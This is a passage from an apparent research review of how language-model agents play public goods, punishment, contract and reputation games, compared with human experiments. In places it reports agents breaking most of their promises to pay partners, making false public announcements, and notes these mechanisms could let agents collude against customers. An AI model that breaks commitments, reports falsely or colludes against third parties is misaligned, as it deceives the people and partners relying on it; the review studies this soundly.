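Qwen3-14B matched the human average but not the human spread, since its groups gave half their endowment in the first round of every run. Bin Tareaf reports variation between groups, not between individual players, so it should be compared with variation between the averages of human groups. If the eight invented people above represented a large population, the averages of random groups of four would have a standard deviation of about 18% of the endowment. For the eight models that matched the human level in the first round, the standard deviation between groups was between 0 and 10% of the endowment.

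The full distributions of contributions also differ widely between models and people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* measured this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For any amount, one can compare the share of players in each group who give that amount or less, and the distance is the largest difference between those shares. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The average distance between models and people was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size. This average covers all ten rounds, so some of the distance arises because the models' contributions do not decline over the rounds as people's do.

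Raising the temperature mainly spread the models' contributions around a single typical amount. Combining models with different settings and prompts came closer to human variation, raising the study's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But two groups with a similar spread can still have different mixes of free-riders and conditional cooperators.

In a commons game, *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all Llama agents as conditional withdrawers, which cooperate but pull back in response to others. It classified none as free-riders, compared with about 30% of people. The human figure comes from a different game, so the exact gap isn't very informative, but the change of game alone probably doesn't explain the complete absence of free-riders.

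### Responses to payoffs and to other players

People give more when the marginal per-capita return is higher, and further training seems to make language models respond the same way. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues compared three training stages in seven families of small open models. Base models had learned only to predict text, fine-tuned models had then learned from example answers, and aligned models had further training based on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played 200 rounds together and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table shows how often the models contributed.

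| Return per token | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| 0.6 | 58.6% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |

Base models hardly reacted to the return, but models at the other two stages contributed about ten percentage points less often at the lowest return than at the highest. People in experiments also contribute less when the return is lower, but Liu and colleagues collected no human data, so they cannot say whether the size of the drop is similar. The averages also combine other game settings and do not isolate the effect of group size.

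Showing the models records of earlier contributions and earnings also reduced their giving. When the game might continue, giving was 16 percentage points lower for fine-tuned models and 22 points lower for aligned ones. When the prompt announced a final round, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, even though past play then has no bearing on which choice earns more. The models may therefore have been reacting to how others had behaved, as conditional cooperators do. However, the effect varied widely between model families, and the prompts without records were also shorter, which may explain some of the difference.

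In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) placed artificial players among groups of people. Some of these players gave everything and others gave nothing. People were as likely to lower their contributions next to players who gave nothing as to raise them next to players who gave everything.

When asked about hypothetical contributions, the largest Qwen2.5 model also responded to others much as people do. It gave 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token that the others gave on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. But its contributions did not decline in actual play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* concludes that the models are static players, which choose a strategy for the general type of game and do not revise it from round to round.

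Contributions could also stay flat even if the agents respond to one another. Suppose each agent gives four tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. If everyone gives ten tokens, everyone will give ten again in the next round, though each agent would react if the others changed. A better test would place a free-rider in the group and measure how the others respond.

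### Known human effects, exaggerated

A simulation might be useful without matching human contributions exactly, as long as it predicts how they change under a new rule. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this by repeating three human experiments with GPT-4o-mini agents:

| Change to the game | People | GPT-4o-mini agents |
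|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" instead of the "Taxation Game" | 60% instead of 40% | Above 60% instead of below 40% |
| Making contributions visible | 6 points more | 25 points more |
| Giving the richest player poorer partners instead of equally rich ones | Richest player gives less | 44% instead of 63% |

The agents changed their contributions in the same direction as human players each time, but making contributions visible had about four times the effect it had on humans. That estimate is uncertain because there were only five games with visible contributions and five without. The reported p-value of 0.016 is what a standard test gives when it treats all 40 agents as independent, but agents in the visible games learned one another's contributions.

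In another test, the agents played five rounds. Two members of each group were told that they were playing the Teamwork Game, and the other two that they were playing the Taxation Game. Contributions fell from 75% to 55% in the first pair and rose from 30% to 45% in the second. Sreedhar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the effect of the name fades, as a similar effect does when people play another game. But the overall average fell only from 52.5% to 50%, so the agents again did not show the decline usually seen in human players.

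Sreedhar and colleagues argue that correctly predicting the direction of an effect can still help policymakers anticipate the results of a policy. It may help them choose ideas to test on people, but many decisions also depend on the size of the effect. For example, if publishing contributions is worth its cost only when giving rises by more than 10 points, the policy looks worthwhile with a 25-point effect but wasteful with a 6-point one.

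### Standing in for people in policy tests

Policymakers would mostly want to simulate rules that nobody has tried yet. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of simulation more directly, using data from a large experiment reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025). That experiment varied 14 features of the game, including group size, length and the return, and some versions allowed messages, rewards or punishment.

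Na and colleagues wrote profiles of individual players based on how they had played in 366 of the human games. They then gave the profiles to simulated players and compared the results with 250 games that had new participants and new rules. A simulation scores 0 if it predicts group earnings no better than a baseline that assumes uniform contributions, and 100 if it comes as close as another sample of people would.

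| Information given to the simulated players | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| General personas from three existing collections | −8.7 to 18.6 |
| How sharply a person withdraws after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| Every feature that the person's record supported | 62.5 |

Without a profile, the simulation was of no use for predicting the effects of new rules. Ordinary personal descriptions helped little or not at all. The most useful feature was closely related to conditional cooperation, and adding more features did not clearly help. With that one feature, the simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the reference and a new human sample, although the 95% interval for the score runs from 37.6 to 68.1.

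This is the best evidence that agents could help with policy tests, but it applies to simulations built on records of people playing similar games. The score measures group earnings, so a high value does not show that the simulated players differ from one another as people do.

Telling a model to act like a person may not make it cooperate at human levels. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), such instructions did not remove several models' excessive cooperation. Irrelevant details can also change how much a model contributes. Bin Tareaf found that presenting an agent's description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions by 21% of the endowment, more than three times the effect that making contributions visible has on people's contributions.

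Even profiles based on real behaviour may not carry over to a different kind of decision. When Na and colleagues used profiles from one type of game to simulate another, such as bargaining, the gains were uneven and some predictions were worse than with no profile. Before relying on the predicted size of a policy's effect, a policymaker would therefore need human data from a situation close to the one the policy will affect, and a trial with people.

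## Paying to punish free-riders

Many public goods experiments add a second stage to each round, in which players see what each person contributed and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. Economists call this costly punishment, and among people it tends to keep contributions high. Language-model agents given this option have often rewarded other players instead, and in some groups punishment has wiped out more earnings than the public good created.

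### Why enforcement is also a public good

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran a classic version of this experiment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). According to *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which adapts the experiment for language models, people's contributions stayed high when participants could punish one another and decayed when they could not.

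Selfish players would have trouble using punishment to stop free-riding. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the marginal per-capita return is 0.4. A player then earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by giving them. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, a member who spends five takes 15 from the free-rider, which is more than free-riding gained. If the free-rider then gives 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three members receives 8 more. After subtracting the five tokens spent, the punisher gains 3, while the two members who did not punish gain 8 each.

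Every member would therefore like someone else to do the punishing, which economists call second-order free-riding. If players know which round is last, punishing in that round has no later benefit, so a selfish player won't do it. By backward induction, the threat of punishment disappears from the earlier rounds too. In a game without a known end, a patient selfish player may still find punishing worthwhile.

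*Exploring Causal Mechanisms* also reports a game in which four agents played for up to ten rounds, with 20 credits each and a punishment stage. When the agents were instructed to maximize their own final earnings, contributions stayed near zero, even though they could punish one another for giving nothing.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and one whose members could do neither. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount, people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even when they had first preferred the other. By the final rounds, 92.9% had joined it.

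### The institution-choice game for language models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built their experiment on this design. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds without talking. Each round has three steps:

1. Each agent joins either the sanctioning institution or the sanction-free one.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies each institution's pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among that institution's members.
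3. Members of the sanctioning institution see one another's contributions and can use a further 20 tokens to respond. A reward token costs its giver 1 and adds 1 to the recipient's earnings. A punishment token also costs 1, but removes 3.

An agent in the sanctioning institution that contributes c tokens earns

(20 − c) + 1.6C/N + 20 − (p + r) + R − 3P,

where C is the institution's total contribution and N its number of members. The agent hands out p punishment and r reward tokens, and receives P and R of them. If all seven contribute everything and nobody uses sanctions, each earns 0 + 32 + 20 = 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each earns 20 + 0 + 20 = 40.

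The paper mentions the second 20 tokens only for members of the sanctioning institution. If the others did not receive them, joining would itself be worth 20 tokens, and a high share of joiners would be weak evidence of support for sanctions.

Both groups must have received the extra tokens, based on the earnings of agents using OpenAI's o1-mini. These agents contributed 5.39 tokens on average, so their average earnings before the extra tokens were 20 + 0.6 × 5.39 = 23.2. They chose the sanctioning institution 28% of the time, so giving the extra tokens only to its members would have raised the average to at most 28.8. Rewards and punishments could not have raised it further, because rewards only move tokens between agents and punishments only destroy them, but the agents earned 39.83. A sample of the data shown to agents also lists 20 extra tokens for a member of the sanction-free institution.

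Agents may still have misunderstood the offer at first. An alternative prompt, which presented the game as a community project, mentioned the extra tokens only for the group with sanctions, so they could look like a bonus for joining it. In the single run with that prompt, o1-mini chose sanctions 28.6% of the time, about as often as before, so the apparent bonus had little or no effect.

The temptation to free-ride also changes as agents move between institutions. In an institution with seven members, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, but with two members it gets back 0.8. An agent alone in an institution gets back 1.6, so it should contribute everything even if it is purely selfish.

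### Generous models and costly sanctions

The table compares the models with the people in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. The last column is the difference between what agents earned and what they would have earned from the same contributions without punishment.

| Players | Tokens given (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
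| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
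| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the other four traditional models. They ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which they could afford to run only once.

High contributions did not guarantee high earnings. Llama-3.3-70B agents gave five tokens more than GPT-4o agents but earned slightly less, because they punished one another and GPT-4o agents almost never did. At high effort, o3-mini agents gave more than twice as much as o1-mini agents but earned less than the 40 tokens each would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

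People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Rewards in this game only transfer tokens between agents, so agents that reward one another equally neither gain nor lose. If the ratio in the table counts tokens, each Llama agent gave away about 18 reward tokens a round, nearly all it had, and received about as many in return.

Rewards can encourage contributions if they go mainly to generous members, but discouraging one free-rider among seven agents takes far more tokens with rewards than with punishment. The free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. Six punishment tokens, one from each of the others, would more than cancel this gain. With rewards, the group would have to give each of the six contributors 16 more tokens than the free-rider, or 96 in total.

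Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models may not understand deterrence, but there was little free-riding to deter among the traditional models. The study defines free-riding as giving five tokens or fewer, and no agent run on a traditional model ever did this. The o1-mini agents free-rode in 69% of decisions, but most had joined the sanction-free institution, where nobody could punish them.

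The researchers describe four patterns over the 15 rounds:

- **Increasingly cooperative:** the four traditional models reached high contributions and kept them up. All but GPT-4o-mini almost always chose sanctions.
- **Increasingly defecting:** o1-mini agents left the sanctioning institution, and their contributions fell towards zero.
- **No change:** o3-mini agents at low and medium effort gave about ten tokens every round, whatever happened.
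- **Unstable:** o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini agents switched between cooperation and defection. This pattern rests on one run of each model.

Every version of the game offered sanctions, so it is unclear how much they added to the cooperative pattern. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.8 tokens even in a run where a punishment token removed only 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 in a run where a punishment token cost 3 instead of 1. The model might well have given as much with no threat of punishment.

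### Willingness to punish a single offender

Li and Shirado measured willingness to punish more directly by confronting every model with an offender in two one-decision games. In the first, the model has just given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. It can pay to remove 30 of the partner's points. In the second, the model sees one player take points from another and can pay to remove 30 of the taker's points.

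Li and Shirado asked each model 100 times and compared models from the same company with and without built-in reasoning. The table also includes results from a single round of their public goods game. Each cell gives the number of trials out of 100, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Contributed to the public good | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
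|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Traditional models were often willing to pay to punish an offender. Even GPT-4o, which hardly punished anyone in the institution-choice game, paid to punish on another player's behalf in 98 of 100 trials. It rarely punished its own partner, so its willingness depended heavily on the situation.

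Reasoning models punished their own partners less than their non-reasoning counterparts did in all five comparisons. When the victim was someone else, however, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished slightly more, so the paper's abstract is inaccurate in describing reasoning models as consistently less willing to enforce norms. The experiments tested single decisions, so they don't show whether the offender would have behaved better afterwards.

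### Groups with and without punishment

Bin Tareaf tested whether punishment raises contributions by having small open-weight models play the same game with and without it. The models played in groups of four, in the ten-round game that showed no human-like decline in contributions. In the version with punishment, each point an agent spent on punishing removed three points from its target.

The option to punish reduced final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Agents paid to punish in nearly every run of a typical model, spending a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. At that rate, each agent loses ten points a round on average, 2.5 as a punisher and 7.5 as a target. Each agent earns only 12 points more under full cooperation than under universal free-riding, so this much punishment cancels most of the possible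 gain.

Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Heavy punishment may have discouraged giving, but low contributions may also have led to more punishment. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had little room to improve because they already gave almost everything in the last round without punishment. People gave about 15% by then, so there was far more room for punishment to raise their contributions.

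*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* also found no gain from punishment with Qwen2.5 models of any size it tested, compared with a gain of about 12 tokens among people. This fits its broader finding that these models choose a contribution level and hardly revise it, so they would not respond to a fine either.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a model that does respond to punishment. Its groups used punishment in every repeated run and always finished with higher contributions than they did without the option. After the first punishments, they kept giving more without further punishment, as deterrence should work. The paper presents this model as an example of one that reproduces the human effect, so the result shows that the effect is possible in language models but doesn't establish how common it is.

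### Fines in a fishery

A commons needs a form of punishment that does not damage the resource, such as the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's case studies. GovSim has no fines, and its fishers can retaliate only by overfishing.

Suppose GovSim let fishers give up some of their own catch to confiscate part of another's, at the same one-to-three rate. The lake holds 100 tons, four fishers take ten tons each and Luke takes 40. If each of the four gives up 2.5 tons, Luke loses 30 and keeps ten. The fine comes out of fish Luke has already caught, so it doesn't change how many are left in the lake.

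Second-order free-riding is still tempting, because a fisher who lets the other three pay saves 2.5 tons. But the potential benefit of enforcement is larger than in a one-round public goods game. Even a fisher who paid the whole ten tons alone would gain if that prevented the lake from collapsing with many months left to fish.

### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and may impair it. The traditional models they tested contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models 5.4 to 12.6. The agents' written explanations match their behaviour. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the explanations, and it found cooperative arguments in 91.5% of contribution decisions in groups that grew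 more cooperative and 28.1% in groups that increasingly defected.

The explanations do not establish what caused the choices. Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini also differ in more than reasoning, because different companies trained them on different data and for different purposes. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its comparison of later models, which differ in training data, scale, safety tuning and the use of human feedback.

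By contrast, o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort setting, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from one unstable run, in which 30% of decisions were free-riding, so it does not show that more reasoning makes o3-mini generous. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning reduces giving.

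Li and Shirado provide better evidence for such an effect, because some of their comparisons use one model throughout. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the prompt asked for 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to review its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7%. Extended thinking stopped Qwen3-30B from contributing at all, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices.

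Similar tests in other games also gave uneven results. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), written reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most in a trust game, by 93 percentage points. In this game, one player hands over money in the hope that the other will return some. In the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, the strongest models often cooperated every time, with or without reasoning.

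A large change in cooperation after a new instruction may also have little to do with reasoning. Bin Tareaf found that asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points, and that listing the two options in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Li and Shirado did not randomise the order of the options, and they recommend doing so in future work.

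All the models in the institution-choice game date from 2024 or early 2025. Affonso tested some newer ones and found that turning built-in reasoning on or off in the same model made almost no difference. Across ten cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. These averages include several kinds of game, so they could hide an effect specific to public goods.

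Cooperation does not consistently rise or fall between model generations either. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3, which has built-in reasoning. Google's result suggests that reasoning does not inevitably lead to free-riding.

Li and Shirado took their title from a study of people, in which participants who had to decide quickly cooperated more than those who deliberated. Later experiments with people have had mixed results. Comparing models to people may also mislead, because a model writing out more steps is not equivalent to a person taking more time to decide.

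The type of game may explain part of the disagreement. A model that reasons about how to maximize its immediate payoff will give nothing to a public good, but in a fishery a patient selfish player can gain from restraint. In the fishery setting, van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models outlasted general-purpose models of similar size, and extended reasoning also helped a group survive in one experiment with self-written laws. Reasoning may therefore make agents better at pursuing a goal without determining whether that goal includes the group's welfare.

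One way to test this is to give the same model a public goods game with a return above 1, so that contributing also raises the contributor's own payoff. If reasoning mainly helps a model find its own best payoff, turning it on should raise contributions in that game and lower them in the usual one. If reasoning makes the model less willing to give in general, contributions should fall in both.

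## Contracts and reputation in place of punishment

Peer punishment destroys earnings, and someone has to volunteer to pay for it. A group can avoid both problems if free-riders automatically owe the others a payment or lose the cooperation of future partners. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four such arrangements in *CoopEval*, using the same models and games for each. Contracts raised cooperation the most and reputation the least, although reputation did much better in a different experiment with groups of 20.

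### Four ways to make contributing pay

CoopEval's public goods game has three players with one point each, which they either keep or contribute. Contributed points grow by half and all three players share them equally, so each point returns 0.5 to every player. If everyone contributes, each earns 1.5, and if nobody does, each earns 1. A lone free-rider earns 2. The four mechanisms change this situation in different ways:

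- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. If the others respond to free-riding by no longer contributing, the free-rider gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 in every later round, of which there are four on average.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round but can see those partners' past choices, so a free-rider loses the cooperation of strangers. One version shows only a partner's own record. The other also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, because a player who held back to punish a free-rider otherwise looks like a free-rider too.
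- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. Suppose it contributes for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise keeps the delegated points. A player who alone stays out then earns 1 instead of 2, because the mediator no longer contributes for the other two.
- **Contract:** players agree on payments attached to each choice. These payments move points between players but cannot create any.

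When the game uses a mediator or a contract, each agent proposes one, and the agents vote for all the proposals they approve of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and the program breaks ties at random. A contract takes effect only if every player then signs it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For mechanisms that depend on future rounds, the result assumes that those rounds are likely enough. In the proof, players cooperate as planned and return to free-riding if anyone deviates. But universal free-riding remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theorem doesn't predict that agents will cooperate.

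### A one-point fine

Suppose the three players sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their point pays a fine of one point, half to each of the other two. One player's earnings are then:

| The other two players | Contribute, no contract | Keep, no contract | Contribute, with contract | Keep, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One contributes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
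| Neither contributes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.5 more by keeping the point than by contributing it if there is no contract, and 0.5 less if there is one. Under the contract, a contributor earns 1.5 even if both of the others free-ride, because their fines replace the returns their contributions would have produced. The players therefore don't have to trust one another, as long as they trust that the fines will be collected.

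The contract also avoids second-order free-riding. Nobody pays to impose the fine, and a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so no player can stay out while the others remain bound. If the other two are ready to sign, a selfish player can expect 1.5 from signing and 1 from refusing.

### What the models did

The other three dilemmas are two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge the lowest price.

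Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every possible line-up of models three times and told each agent to maximize its own points.

In CoopEval's single-shot games without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other dilemmas but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. It had almost always contributed in Li and Shirado's single-round game, which had the same return on each point. But CoopEval asked it to reason step by step, which had reduced its contributions in Li and Shirado's tests. The instruction to maximize points may also have mattered, so the near-universal defection in CoopEval doesn't show how these models behave without a selfish goal.

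The next table shows the effect of each mechanism. In the public goods game, the average payoff is 1 plus half the share of points that players contribute, so readers can calculate the contribution rate from it. The last column averages results across all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Public goods: average payoff | Public goods: share contributed | All four dilemmas |
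|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 1.051 | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, own record only | 1.086 | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 1.166 | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 1.237 | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 1.438 | 88% | 80% |

Contracts were the only mechanism that did better in the public goods game than across the four dilemmas. One likely reason is that the other mechanisms suffer more when one of the three players makes a mistake. If each player delegates to the mediator 80% of the time, all three do so only about half the time. Under a good contract, contributing is the best choice even when another player makes a mistake, and 94% of the contracts that models proposed for this game had that property. Mediators proposed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were more likely to fail.

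Contracts also made it possible to lose more points than by contributing alongside free-riders, because the agents in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments could propose payments much larger than the one point at stake. With contracts, Claude averaged 0.846 points in the public goods game, less than it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, while Qwen averaged 1.776. The margin of error on Claude's figure is 0.624. If that is a standard error over the three repetitions, Claude must have averaged less than 0.5 in at least one of them, which is impossible without a contract. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

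Under the reputation systems, all models except the two Gemini versions free-rode in 50 to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game. Across the dilemmas, models then defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler reputation system worked better when the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, although this should weaken the incentive to protect a good reputation.

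In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier for models to use because they state the new incentives openly, whereas reputation requires an agent to interpret another agent's history and guess how that agent will act. The agents also had no agreed standard for judging one another's records. The ranking therefore applies only to these versions of the mechanisms, and a reputation system with a shared standard might do better.

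Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common. Contributions to the public good rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to zero without a mechanism. This improvement is encouraging, but the simulation included only the six existing models, none of them built to exploit the mechanism. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, selection favoured selfish assistants.

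### Reputation in groups of twenty

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed a reputation system for groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents. The prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. In the public goods scenario, the agents played residents deciding whether to join an energy-saving programme that helped the community but inconvenienced those who joined. They talked in pairs and could change their decision every five rounds.

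No central authority kept the scores. Reputations formed and spread as follows:

1. After a conversation, each agent wrote a short judgement of the other, covering trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence, with a score from −1 to 1. It also judged itself.
2. An agent with a strong opinion of the other's behaviour could gossip about it to one listener of its choice. The listener rated how credible the gossip was, partly from the gossiper's own reputation, and updated its private judgement.
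3. Agents decided whether to keep each other as possible future partners.

An agent's reputation was visible only to agents that had met it or heard gossip about it, and those agents could have different opinions of it. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. The investment game is a version of the trust game.

| Version of the system | Energy programme | Prisoner's dilemma | Investment game |
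|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 85% | 93% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 29% | 46% | 26% |
| Neither | 19% | 9% | 17% |

Without reputation or gossip, only about four of the 20 residents joined the energy programme, so most of the altruistic agents stayed out too. With both, about 17 joined, including at least seven of the ten self-interested agents. Gossip added little to the effect of reputation. About 90% of it was positive, so agents rarely used it to warn each other about free-riders.

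It is less clear that fear of a bad reputation caused the change. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, an agent that loses partners also loses chances to earn. But a resident whom everyone avoids still benefits from the energy that others save, so a purely selfish resident would have little reason to join. The system also asked agents to judge their own helpfulness after every conversation, which could have encouraged them to join even if nobody else had reacted. A version in which agents judge only themselves would help separate the two explanations.

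The results are much better than CoopEval's, but the conditions were more favourable. Half the agents were described as altruistic, all received the same criteria for judging others, and they could drop bad partners. CoopEval's agents had selfish goals, saw only raw records and were paired at random.

### What each mechanism needs from outside the group

Each mechanism depends on something that the players cannot create just by agreeing to it:

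| Mechanism | What someone has to provide | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Proof of who contributed, and the power to collect payments | The contract is only a promise, and free-riding pays again |
| Mediation | A mediator that keeps to its published rule and controls the delegated choices | A player can delegate and still secretly keep the point |
| Repetition | A likely future, and names that stay with the players | A free-rider can come back under a new name |
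| Reputation | Lasting names, honest records and similar standards for judging them | Free-riders escape blame, or contributors get it |

In CoopEval, the program provided all of this perfectly, except for shared standards. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, though. Free-riding gains an agent 0.5 points, so with a one-point fine, contributing is still the better choice if the agent expects to be fined more than half the times it free-rides. A larger fine would work with less reliable enforcement, but would do more harm when imposed on a contributor by mistake.

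*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that had to pay for each other's moves to cross a board. Without a contract, agents broke an average of 32% of their promises to pay, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% of games with a contract that a program carried out automatically.

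When the contract was in ordinary language and a separate model judged at every turn what it required, both players succeeded in only 46% of these games. Both kinds of contract covered only part of the help that players needed, and agents with the ordinary-language version were less willing to arrange the rest, often refusing further trades by saying they already had a contract. Poor enforcement does not seem to explain the low success rate, because Wyse and colleagues found that the judging model was highly accurate.

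Reputation depends on reliable information. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* analyzes a game without a known end, in which helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. Players alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. If everyone refuses to help known defectors, helping is worthwhile when

c ≤ γb,

where γ is how much a player values the next round compared with this one. The donor pays c now to remain eligible for b next time. If only the two players involved know what happened, a refusal has no later cost and selfish players never help. Public reports from recipients can restore the incentive, but it disappears again if those reports are false. Language models often broke their public announcements in Shi and colleagues' games, so a designer cannot take honest reports for granted.

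Honest agents can also disagree. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that cooperation is unstable when people form their opinions of one another independently. In one of the paper's own experiments, simple learning programs picked apples from a shared orchard. They harvested more sustainably when they shared opinions more widely, but each program's reputation also directly changed the reward it learned from, so a bad reputation lowered that reward even if no other program reacted to it.

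A lasting identity may be the hardest requirement for software agents to meet, because an operator can shut one down and start a copy under another name. Shuffling the agents' labels every round, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, would make any of these reputation systems useless. A contract could still work under temporary names if the enforcer can collect payment before the agent disappears, for example from a deposit.

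Reliable enforcement also helps groups whose cooperation harms outsiders. Tewolde warns that these mechanisms could support collusion, and CoopEval's traveler's dilemma is an example. Full cooperation there means both sellers charge the highest price, which benefits them at their customers' expense.

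## Norms set by vote when payoffs are hidden

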